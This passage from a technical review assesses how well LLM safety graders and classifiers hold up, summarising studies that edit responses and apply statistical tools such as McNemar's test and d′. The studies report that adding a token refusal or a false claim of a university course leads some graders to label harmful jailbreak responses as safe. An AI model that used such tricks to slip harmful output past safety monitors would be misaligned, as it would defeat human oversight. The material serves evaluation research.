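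Real scores do cluster near the top of a scale. In Ayyagari's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench an average of 9.58 out of 10, leaving only 0.42 points for any improvement. A safety test has the same problem if the original responses are already plainly harmful and the edits make them worse, or if they are refusals and the edits make them safer. A researcher can avoid most of this problem by starting from responses in the middle of the scale or by editing in the direction that has more room.

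### Equal means, different movement

A net reaction of 0.7 can occur because every response's score rises by 0.7 (on a whole-number scale, this would be an average over repeated gradings), or because one score in ten rises by 7 and the rest don't change. If every original scores 3 and the cut-off for "harmful" is 5, the first pattern changes no verdicts and the second changes a tenth of them. In the second case, the grader has missed 90% of the content edits and reacted strongly to the rest.

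To tell such patterns apart, a researcher needs the paired differences, which are each edited version's score minus its original's score. Pairing also makes the test more precise because it removes variation between responses. Suppose the scores of 100 responses have a standard deviation of 2.5 and rise by 0.7 on average after editing. If the researcher treats the originals and edited versions as unrelated groups, the standard error of the rise is about 0.35, so the rise is only about two standard errors. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their mean is 0.1, and the same rise is seven standard errors.

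Comparing whole distributions can also detect changes that leave the mean the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for example, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values at or below each point. For the two patterns above, the gap is 0.9, because 90% of the values in one are below 0.7 and none of the values in the other are.

The comparison has to use the paired differences rather than the raw scores. If ten responses go from 2 to 6 and ten others go from 6 to 2, the distribution of raw scores stays the same even though every score has changed. To test whether content and neutral edits produce different distributions of change, a researcher can randomly swap the labels "content" and "neutral" within each response many times and count how often the gap between the two distributions is at least as large as the observed one.

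Binary verdicts need a different test. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. If n₁ responses go from "safe" to "harmful" and n₂ go from "harmful" to "safe", the statistic is

(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂).

If 18 verdicts change to "harmful" and 4 change to "safe", McNemar's statistic is 196/22, or 8.9. In the exact version of the test, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.004 if both directions are equally likely. With 11 changes in each direction, the statistic would be 0, even though the same number of verdicts had changed. McNemar's test therefore detects net movement in one direction and should be reported beside the flip rate.

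The test cannot distinguish a reaction to content from a general rise in "harmful" verdicts when it compares originals with content edits, because both would shift verdicts in the same direction. Comparing each response's neutral version with its content version solves this in the same way as the difference in differences.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* uses the exact calculation to compare how many passages a grader switches from neutral to biased when noise is added with how many it switches from biased to neutral. Repeated grading of the same text should produce about equal numbers of both, so an imbalance is evidence that the noise had an effect, though the effect may only be that the verdicts became more random. For example, if a grader had called 90 passages neutral and 10 biased, and a tenth of each group flipped at random, nine would change to biased and one to neutral.

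Many studies make several edits to each response, and the resulting scores are not independent. Seven versions of one alarming reply will probably all score high. A mixed-effects model allows for this. For version j of response i, it takes the form

score = β₀ + β₁ × edited + β₂ × content + uᵢ + error,

where "edited" is 1 for every edited version and "content" is 1 only for content edits. The term uᵢ is a random effect, a separate offset for each response, which the model assumes to come from a normal distribution. β₁ is the baseline shift and β₂ the net reaction to content, so grader A would have β₁ = 1.2 and β₂ = 0.7. The basic model assumes the same β₂ for every response and would miss the pattern in which one response in ten moves by 7. Letting β₂ vary between responses would reveal at least that the reactions are uneven.

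### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the same two influences using labelled responses. Let H be the true-positive rate, here called the hit rate, and F the false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, measures how far apart the grader places harmful and safe responses. The criterion, c, measures how readily it says "harmful", and a lower value means more readily.

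| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After a general rise in scores | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.70 | −0.62 |
| After better detection | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.32 | −0.32 |

The last two rows have the same hit rate, so only the false alarms show that the general rise brought no improvement. d′ stays almost the same under that rise, but Youden's J (H − F) would fall from 0.60 to 0.52, suggesting that the grader had got worse. In a test with minimal edits to safe responses, the content versions can serve as the harmful set and the neutral versions as the safe set. A baseline shift then mostly changes c, while a stronger reaction to content raises d′.

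This separation assumes that the grader's underlying scores for harmful and safe responses follow two normal curves of equal width. If one curve is wider, moving the threshold changes d′ as well. The formulas also give infinite values when H or F is 0 or 1, so researchers usually add half a response to each count. This correction limits d′ in a small test. With 15 harmful and 15 safe items, even a perfect record gives H = 15.5/16 and a d′ of about 3.7.

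Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the two measures to 13 tested models, not to graders. A hit was the refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm was the refusal of a safe one. The researchers kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt across eight kinds of instruction and three levels of clarity. Mean c was 0.30 with prompts that told the model to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that told it to answer directly, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Clearer prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but had no significant effect on d′, which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Someone who looked only at refusals of unsafe requests would have concluded that clearer prompts made the models better at recognising harm.

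The kind of instruction had a small effect on d′, but some of it may come from the scoring. A clarifying question counts as a non-refusal, so a model that answers an unsafe request with a question gets a miss. Prompts that encouraged such questions had one of the lower d′ values (2.28, against 2.46 for prompts to answer directly). The labels were also imperfect. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, first classified the responses, and the final labels matched one human rater's on 68.6% of 105 responses. To save money, the researchers gave the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, only 28 to 30 requests each, so their d′ values are rough.

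### A main effect of the grader and an interaction

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the regression framework that UK AISI summarises in *LLM judges on trial*. It estimates how good the tested models are and how the graders behave in a single analysis. For scores from 1 to 10, the framework assumes that each response has a position on a hidden continuous scale, and that a series of cut-points divides this scale into the ten scores. The position is a sum:

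position = β₀ + grader effect + tested-model effect + effect of this grader with this model.

The framework estimates the cut-points from the data, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. This addresses one weakness of averages. It also helps with scores near either end of the scale, as long as some of them still vary. If every version gets a 10, no model can recover the differences between them.

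The grader effect is a main effect, which moves all of a grader's scores by the same amount on the hidden scale, so a strict grader with no other bias still ranks the tested models correctly. The last term is an interaction, which measures how far a grader departs from its usual strictness for one model's responses, and it can reverse a ranking. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a grader that favours responses from its own model family.

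The same statistical model works for minimal edits if the version of the response (original, neutral or content) replaces the tested model as a factor. Grader A's scores average 4.0 over the three versions and grader B's average 3.5, and this difference is a main effect of the grader. Grader B's net reaction to content is 0.6 larger than grader A's (1.3 − 0.7), which is an interaction between grader and content. Only the interaction is relevant to which grader responds better to what a response says.

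Dubois and colleagues show how much the distinction can affect measures of agreement. In one of their examples, human and model graders score the same answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is below zero. When the researchers remove each grader's main effect and simulate the scores again, alpha is much higher. The graders had disagreed mostly about how strict to be, and much less about which answers were better. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appears to present the same framework, notes that such simulations need no new grading.

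The framework is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. UK AISI recommends this for evaluations with little or noisy data. A researcher can also use the framework to argue that an effect is absent, by deciding beforehand what range of effects is too small to matter and then checking whether the whole 95% interval falls inside it. A non-significant result alone cannot support this conclusion.

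All of the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so the paper shows how to find such biases but not how common they are. Its framework also cannot isolate a cause the way an edit can. In another example, Dubois and colleagues include the difference in length between two responses as a predictor and conclude that the grader prefers longer text regardless of quality. But longer responses often contain more information, and a regression on unedited responses separates length from quality only as well as its other variables measure quality. Padding a response without adding information tests the preference for length directly.

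### A complete test: automatic reviewers and flawed papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used most of these methods together in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They tested whether systems that write reviews of research papers respond when a paper's reasoning becomes faulty. The same design would work almost unchanged as a test of safety graders.

One study used GPT-4o-mini to make 391 flawed versions of 133 accepted papers from conferences on AI and language processing. Some edits changed a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. Others added a result that the experiments did not support, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, such as by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. Another model, Phi-4, made 540 neutral versions by switching between active and passive voice or between American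 and British spelling, adding small language errors, or rearranging the layout.

Three researchers in language processing checked 92 of the flawed versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly (0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The neutral versions are also an imperfect match for the flawed ones, because they contained more edits on average (5.8 against 2.6) and came from a different model. If reviewers liked GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, that preference could hide part of a drop in scores, and the neutral baseline would not remove it.

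Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed every version. Eight were general-purpose models given either a generic prompt or the conference's guidelines, and a ninth was GPT-4.1 with the generic prompt. TreeReviewer divides the work among several instances of a model, and the last two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, were models trained on reviews. Dycke and Gurevych measured three features of each review: the number of comments about the paper's research logic, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score. They then subtracted the values from the same reviewer's review of the original paper.

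For each reviewer and feature, they fitted a mixed-effects model with the paper as a random effect and tested whether the average change differed between the flawed and neutral versions. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 comparisons was significant. Two had p-values below 0.05 before the correction (0.011 and 0.035, both for the share of positive statements), about as many as chance alone would produce in 36 tests.

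A null result could also mean that the test could not detect an effect. To check, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that paraphrased a real review of the original paper for each version. For the flawed versions, it also added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score by a random amount. The same analysis detected a significant difference on all three features, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵.

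They also ranked the reviewers with a standardised difference,

z = |mean change for flawed versions − mean change for neutral versions| / standard deviation for neutral versions,

averaged over the three features. (This z has nothing to do with the one in the formula for d′.) The artificial reviewer scored 1.702. The best real one, Reviewer2, scored 0.126 and the lowest scored 0.018. The ranking of the real reviewers probably means very little. Because the formula takes absolute values, random variation always gives a positive z. With this many versions, a reviewer that ignored the flaws completely would score roughly 0.04 to 0.05, which is near the middle of the actual ranking. A reviewer that became more favourable towards flawed papers would also get a high z.

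The average changes after neutral edits were close to zero for most reviewers, but individual reviews varied widely. In a sample of 48 papers, the reviews of an original and its neutral version shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, depending on the reviewer. Dycke and Gurevych attribute this variation to sensitivity to surface form. Some of the variation is probably noise, since Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer ran at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.4 and might have written different reviews if given the same paper twice.

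The study used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Phi-4 and a reviewer based on Llama 2, and ran the commercial models between May and July 2025. These are well behind the models that developers now use, so the null result is weak evidence about current graders. The researchers also truncated papers that were too long for a model to read reliably, so a reviewer could not react to any flaw in the removed text.

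Even for those models, the result is stronger evidence against a large average reaction than against a rare one. A rough calculation from the number of versions suggests that the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations before correcting for multiple tests. The artificial reviewer reacted to every flaw, but one that reacted just as strongly to only a tenth of them would have had a z of about 0.17, which the test might well have missed.

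## Experiments with edits that should not change the verdict

Dycke and Gurevych used neutral edits as a baseline for their content edits. Three experiments on safety graders used only neutral edits, so they measure invariance (S) but not sensitivity (R). Their results vary widely between graders, and some of the largest effects depend on whether the edits were really neutral.

### Text added around an unchanged response

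In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed piece of text before or after each response without changing the response itself. They took 600 responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attempts. Half complied with a harmful request and half refused. Six of the nine additions, including a disclaimer and a token refusal, made harmful responses sound safer, and the other three made refusals sound more dangerous. A program confirmed that all 2,700 edited versions contained the original text, byte for byte.

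Eight graders scored every version at temperature 0. One was a simple program that searches for refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini served as two graders, once with a general rubric and once with a shorter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content. DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 used the general rubric. The other two were safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

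Zhou and colleagues calculated the flip rate only over responses that the grader originally labelled correctly, so every flip they counted is a new error. They measured the noise floor by grading the unedited responses three times. The table gives their results for the language models, in per cent. The last column shows the result for the addition of pure commentary that affected each grader most.

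| Grader | Noise floor | Token refusal | Claim of a university course | Largest effect of commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
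| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The largest effect on any language model came from the token refusal, which led GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric to change 58 of its 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Only two verdicts changed the other way. Llama Guard 4 was affected more by a false claim that the material was for a university course than by the refusal, and the claim changed 34 of 277 verdicts. Both additions had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus, and no addition changed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts by more than its noise floor.

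DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor was higher than all of its flip rates, so Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the additions affected its verdicts. The floor is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because it counts a response whenever any of three gradings differs. Three independent gradings disagree 1.5 times as often as two, so a floor based on two gradings would be about 3.2%. That is just below DeepSeek-Chat's highest flip rate of 3.5%, but the difference is too small to show an effect.

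An addition can also make a grader noisier. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with itself on 10.0% of the responses that opened with the token refusal, compared with 0.5% of the unedited ones. A floor measured on unedited text misses this extra noise, so Zhou and colleagues also graded some of the edited versions three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was more consistent in its errors. With the claim of a university course, 11.9% of its verdicts changed on all three gradings. (Its noise floor comes from edited versions too, because the service that ran it did not allow repeats on the originals.)

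Noise floors matter at least as much for newer graders. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports a noise floor of 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini at temperature 0. When the researchers reworded the safety policy, 7% to 9% of the model's verdicts changed, but the excess over the floor was only 1.1 percentage points and not significant. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how 25 graders react when the grading request is reworded, recommends always reporting stability against a baseline of repeated runs.

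The errors also varied across the tested models. The token refusal changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on responses from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, but only 8% on responses from GPT-4. If both models complied with every harmful request and opened every response with this refusal, GPT-4o-mini would rate about 61% of Vicuna's responses and 92% of GPT-4's as harmful. The effect also varied by subject, with the same refusal changing 13 of 28 verdicts on disinformation and none of 17 on malware.

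GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal fell to 1.7% with the content-only rubric, so the weakness depended partly on the rubric. The general rubric already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, but this was not enough. The content-only rubric differs in what the grader is told to ignore, but it is also shorter and worded differently, so it is unclear which difference helped. It also produced more false alarms when a closing lecture about danger was added to refusals (2.3%, compared with 0.4% for the general rubric), though the lecture's effect was not significant with either rubric after correction for multiple tests.

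### When an addition makes a new claim

The token refusal and the claim of a university course both assert something the original response did not. Zhou and colleagues report these additions separately from "tone-only" ones, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics. Additions with a new claim changed 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 5.3% of Llama Guard 4's. Tone-only additions changed 2.1% and 1.7% of these models' correct verdicts, respectively, and no more than 0.6% of any other language model's.

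The tone-only effects are above the noise floors of these two graders, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the effects of the new claims. The reflection on ethics had the largest effect, on GPT-4o-mini, where it moved 14 verdicts to "safe" and 5 to "unsafe". This difference is not significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.064 even before correction). Verdicts changed more often than under repeated grading, so the addition probably affected them, but it is less clear that it made the grader more lenient overall. Zhou and colleagues call the tone-only results suggestive.

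The larger effects come from edits that add a claim, and it is debatable whether such edits are neutral. Under a rubric about usable help, a token refusal is neutral because a reader can still follow the instructions after it. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, applies this rule by counting a safety disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance.

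Other rubrics treat refusal as part of the construct. StrongREJECT, a common rubric for scoring jailbreaks, uses a formula that *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives as

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2,

where refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the grader counts a token refusal as a refusal, the score must be 0 whatever comes next. The grading prompt, which *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces, asks whether the response explicitly refuses, so a grader could follow the prompt to the letter and still score a harmful response at 0. Zhou and colleagues' content-only rubric is modelled on StrongREJECT but avoids this, because it takes the safety verdict from a separate question about harmful content.

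Whether adding a disclaimer should change the verdict depends on the rubric. Under the StrongREJECT prompt, the grader should disregard disclaimers except in creative writing, where they make the text less convincing. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle requests for information, has a criterion that rewards appropriate disclaimers and referrals to professionals, so adding a disclaimer could properly change the verdict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scores responses with one classifier for refusal and another for harm. Adding a token refusal might reasonably change the refusal label, but it should not change the harm label.

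This objection does not apply to the 19.9% result for GPT-4o-mini, because the rubric specified how to grade a refusal followed by harmful detail. The result for Llama Guard 4 is harder to interpret because the classifier received no rubric and may have been trained to be more lenient towards educational material. Its changed verdicts are still errors for an evaluator who wants to know whether a response gives usable help, but they may come from a different standard of harm rather than a failure to respond to the content.

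Human labels support treating most of the flips as errors. Two annotators checked 145 items, including 100 flips, and found that none of the additions had changed the content of the response. They confirmed 90 of the 100 flips as errors by the grader, including all 44 on harmful responses. The benchmark had mislabelled the other ten as refusals when they contained usable harmful detail. However, about half of the sampled flips came from the keyword program, and the annotator who labelled every item was one of the researchers. The second annotator, who did not know the hypothesis or which items were flips, labelled only 40 items.

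### Changes to one side of a comparison

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders that compare two responses and either pick the safer one or choose a tie. The graders came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, all now several generations old. The dataset had 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about topics such as self-harm, toxicity and misinformation.

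In the tie test, the grader compares a response with an edited copy of that response. The researchers added an apologetic refusal, a false source or a closing offer of further help, or had a model reword the response at greater length. To test position, they left the text unchanged and measured whether the grader preferred the first or second copy. They treat a tie as the correct answer in every case. The score is the share of comparisons that the edited copy wins minus the share it loses, so 0 means no overall preference. A grader that picks winners at random would also score about 0, even though it never returns a tie.

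The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation. The grader compares responses from two models, and the researchers then edit all of one model's responses and measure how much its win rate changes. The table shows results for six of the graders, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a preference for the apology, the first position or the longer version.

| Grader | Apology: tie test | Apology: win rate | Position: tie test | Position: win rate | Length: tie test | Length: win rate |
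|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Most graders strongly preferred the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Its win rates moved much less. Both results are consistent with a small bonus for apologies, which would decide every comparison between otherwise identical responses but affect the verdict on different responses only when they are already close. Tests on otherwise identical responses can therefore detect small biases, but they greatly exaggerate the effect on comparisons between models.

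Position had the opposite pattern for several graders. GPT-4o showed no position bias between identical copies, but when the responses differed, their order shifted win rates by 15 points towards the second one. Claude 3 Haiku's shift was 29 points. Most graders can probably detect that two texts are identical, so testing them on identical copies reveals little about how order affects a harder decision. An evaluator can mostly cancel this bias by grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other edits.

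These shifts are well above run-to-run noise. When the same grader was rerun at temperature 0, between 0% and 5.7% of its votes changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out and win rates moved by no more than 0.6 points.

Length shifted win rates by 2 points or less for all 11 graders. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that safety graders resist a length bias that is well known in other settings. The grading prompt may partly explain this result. One of its worked examples shows a response beside a longer rewording of it and gives a tie as the correct answer, which is close to an instruction for handling this edit. Even with this example, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the shorter copy by 25 points in the tie test.

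The objection to Zhou and colleagues' token refusal also applies to the apology results, because the added sentence says that the model cannot respond. A person comparing two copies of the same harmful response might reasonably call the one that acknowledges the problem slightly safer. The human annotators labelled only the original pairs, so the study doesn't show how often people would have called the edited pairs a tie. The objection applies less to the win-rate test, because a token refusal is a poor reason to reverse a judgement between two different responses.

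Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B by majority vote, partly because Claude and Llama were biased toward opposite positions. This panel was less biased than most single graders, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. The researchers chose its members using the results of the same tests, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

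### Responses rewritten in another style

Responses from different models vary in more than their openings and closings. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a whole response affects safety classifiers, using 100 human-labelled responses, 50 harmful and 50 safe. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each one as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. HarmBench's own classifier, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 then graded the originals and the rewrites.

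Bulleted lists raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points for all four classifiers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), by contrast, found that graders were weakest on format changes on most of its benchmarks. Rewriting the text as a story had the largest effect. The table gives the error rates before and after this rewrite, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Classifier | Harmful responses labelled safe | Safe responses labelled harmful | d′ | c |
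|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 1.95 → 1.44 | −0.20 → 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 1.28 → 1.23 | 0.64 → 1.14 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 3.23 → 2.73 | −0.44 → 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 2.93 → 2.97 | −0.29 → −0.57 |

The false negative rate, the share of harmful responses labelled safe, rose by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.20 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma separated harmful from safe stories about as well as before (its d′ hardly changed) but labelled fewer texts of either kind harmful, which is a baseline shift. Llama Guard 3's baseline shifted in the other direction. The HarmBench classifier's criterion shifted, and it also became worse at telling harmful stories from safe ones.

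These figures are rough because they come from only 50 harmful responses, and Eiras and colleagues give no error bars. HarmBench's classifier missed 6 harmful responses before the rewrite and 18 after it. Even if none of the original 6 were among the 18, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.02, so the rewrite probably had some effect, although the study made twelve such comparisons. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, and p is at least 0.06 regardless of which responses it missed.

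Rewriting also risks changing the content. Eiras and colleagues had the rewritten responses labelled again without the original labels, and the new labels matched at least 99% of the old ones. This is good evidence that harmful responses stayed harmful, but weaker evidence that they stayed equally harmful, because a story can lose practical detail and keep the same binary label. In the paper's printed example, the original breaks off mid-sentence and the story adds an ending, so the rewrite changed more than the style.

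Edits meant to preserve meaning can change it much more often when people don't check them. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had six safety classifiers score reworded responses. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the rewordings and decided which ones kept the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs it accepted at its basic setting to be equivalent. In one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard 3's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90 when an instruction to let nobody in is reworded as one to prevent unauthorised access, but the rewording also changes the meaning.

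Pinneri and Louizos also count a response as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the label. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, a response with ten rewordings would count as flipped 40% of the time. Their highest figures, such as 83% for responses that Llama Guard 3 had originally scored as ambiguous, therefore can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' flip rates.

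*Style Over Substance* is the cleanest of these experiments on single responses because adding text leaves all the original content in place. But an addition always makes the response longer and may introduce a claim, and Zhou and colleagues did not vary the length or position of the text they added. Changing the order of responses in a comparison also leaves the text intact, but this works only when the grader sees more than one response. Only rewriting can test a difference such as narrative versus plain instructions, but people must then relabel the rewritten responses, preferably on a scale that shows degrees of harm.

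### What a stable verdict leaves unknown

Zhou and colleagues' data include both harmful responses and refusals, so they would reveal a grader that gives every response the same label. But a grader can tell a plain refusal from a compliant answer with little understanding of harm. Their keyword program has no understanding, yet its correct verdicts never changed under eight of the nine additions, so on those it did at least as well as every language model. Under the ninth, which presented a refusal as if it were the requested information, all 287 of its correct verdicts changed. The program's results are also puzzling because, according to the paper's appendix, it marks any response that contains a refusal phrase as safe, so the token refusal should have made it mark harmful responses as safe.

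Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate of 0.4% for the token refusal therefore has at least two possible explanations, which neutral edits cannot distinguish. The grader may have identified the harmful instructions and disregarded the refusal before them. It may instead label any detailed answer to a harmful request as unsafe, in which case replacing the working instructions with useless ones would not change the label.

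A changed verdict can also be a correction. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of classifiers that also see retrieved documents, notes that a flip rate without correct labels cannot separate corrections from mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' flip rate leaves out corrections. Llama Guard 4 missed 23 of the 300 harmful responses before they were edited. When the researchers added a closing warning about danger, it caught 16 of those 23 and still caught every response it had caught before, so its flip rate was 0.0% although 5.3% of its verdicts had changed. The new verdicts were correct, but the grader changed them because of the warning, which is no better a reason than a disclaimer.

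Pinneri and Louizos found that training a classifier for stability can make it less accurate. They trained each classifier to give the same score to every rewording of a response. When the target was the average score, the three smaller classifiers changed their label on only 3.2% of ambiguous responses, compared with about 59% before training. But their scores drifted towards "safe", and their accuracy on a separate human-labelled set fell by 1.3% relative to its starting level. With a more cautious target, they changed their label on 31.7% of ambiguous responses but their accuracy rose by 2.4%, so choosing a method by label changes alone would have favoured the less accurate one.

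## Experiments with edits that should change the verdict

A grader with steady verdicts may have identified the harmful instructions, or it may just label every detailed answer "unsafe". To find out which, a researcher has to change the instructions themselves. The tests below differ a good deal in how carefully they confirm that the correct verdict has changed, which affects how strong their evidence is.

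### Responses rewritten to reverse the label

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program from RAND, a US research organisation, that can test any grader with both edits that should change its verdict and edits that should not. In the label-flip test, a model rewrites a response so that the correct label reverses but the topic and overall structure stay the same. Another model checks the result, and a person can then accept, change or reject it. The neutral tests alter only the white space, reword the response, or make it longer or shorter.

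The researchers ran these tests on HarmBench and on FORTRESS, a benchmark of misuse that threatens national security or public safety. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses and the edits, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. The graders were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four graders.

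| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged response, graded repeatedly | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| White space changed (three tests) | 50.0 to 61.7 | 72.5 to 82.5 |
| Response reworded | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Response lengthened | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Correct label reversed | 63.3 | 50.0 |

On FORTRESS, the graders did no better than chance on reversed labels. The reported averages and ranges imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got seven of ten right, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick five each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro three. Ten responses are too few to rank the graders, since even the 95% intervals for the best (40% to 89%) and worst (11% to 60%) overlap. The paper also reports a sample of ten responses for HarmBench, but the label-flip scores there are multiples of one fifteenth, so the sample was probably 15.

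These scores count only the verdict on the edited version, so they differ from sensitivity (R). A grader that always answers "harmful" would be right about every response rewritten to be harmful, even though its verdict never changes.

Failed edits may also partly explain the low scores. To reverse the label of a refusal, GPT-4o mini had to write something harmful, which its safety training discourages. The researchers reviewed the edits for both benchmarks and accepted them all unchanged. But when they had GPT-4o add violations to agents' records, they had to correct 14 of 16 by hand, which they blamed mainly on the model's safety guardrails. The same problem probably affected at least some of the label flips.

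Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disrupts graders more than changes of meaning do. The HarmBench averages fit this, since graders scored lower on all three white-space tests than on the label-flip test. The FORTRESS averages contradict it, because graders scored lowest on label flips there, and rewording and lengthening also lowered scores more than white space did. Even on unchanged HarmBench responses, graders matched the expected label only 68.2% of the time, so most of the errors in the white-space tests may have had nothing to do with white space.

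One pair of results suggests that even this comparison is unreliable. The reported ranges imply that on HarmBench, Llama 4 Maverick matched the expected label 93% of the time in one white-space test but only 38% of the time when the response was unchanged. Extra spaces are very unlikely to have caused that much improvement, so the two tests may have used different responses, or the scoring may have gone wrong in one of them. The paper describes this grader as generally the most reliable of the four.

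### Violations added to an agent's record

The harness also edits agents' records, which can run to many messages. One model reads the record and the rubric and plans changes to particular messages. A second makes the changes one at a time, while a third keeps a summary so that later messages stay consistent with the altered ones. The changes either introduce a violation of the rubric or make the record satisfy it.

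Dev and colleagues applied this to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, with 16 records of each kind. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's written reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned. The paper reports only rates of correct and incorrect verdicts, but d′ and c can be calculated from them by treating a violation as the signal.

| Grader | Violations caught | Corrected records passed | d′ | c |
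|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same accuracy, 26 records out of 32, and similar values of d′. They differ mainly in strictness. Opus missed five violations and raised one false alarm, while Gemini missed two and raised four. If 20% of a model's records in a benchmark contained violations, Opus would flag about 19% of the records at these rates and Gemini about 38%.

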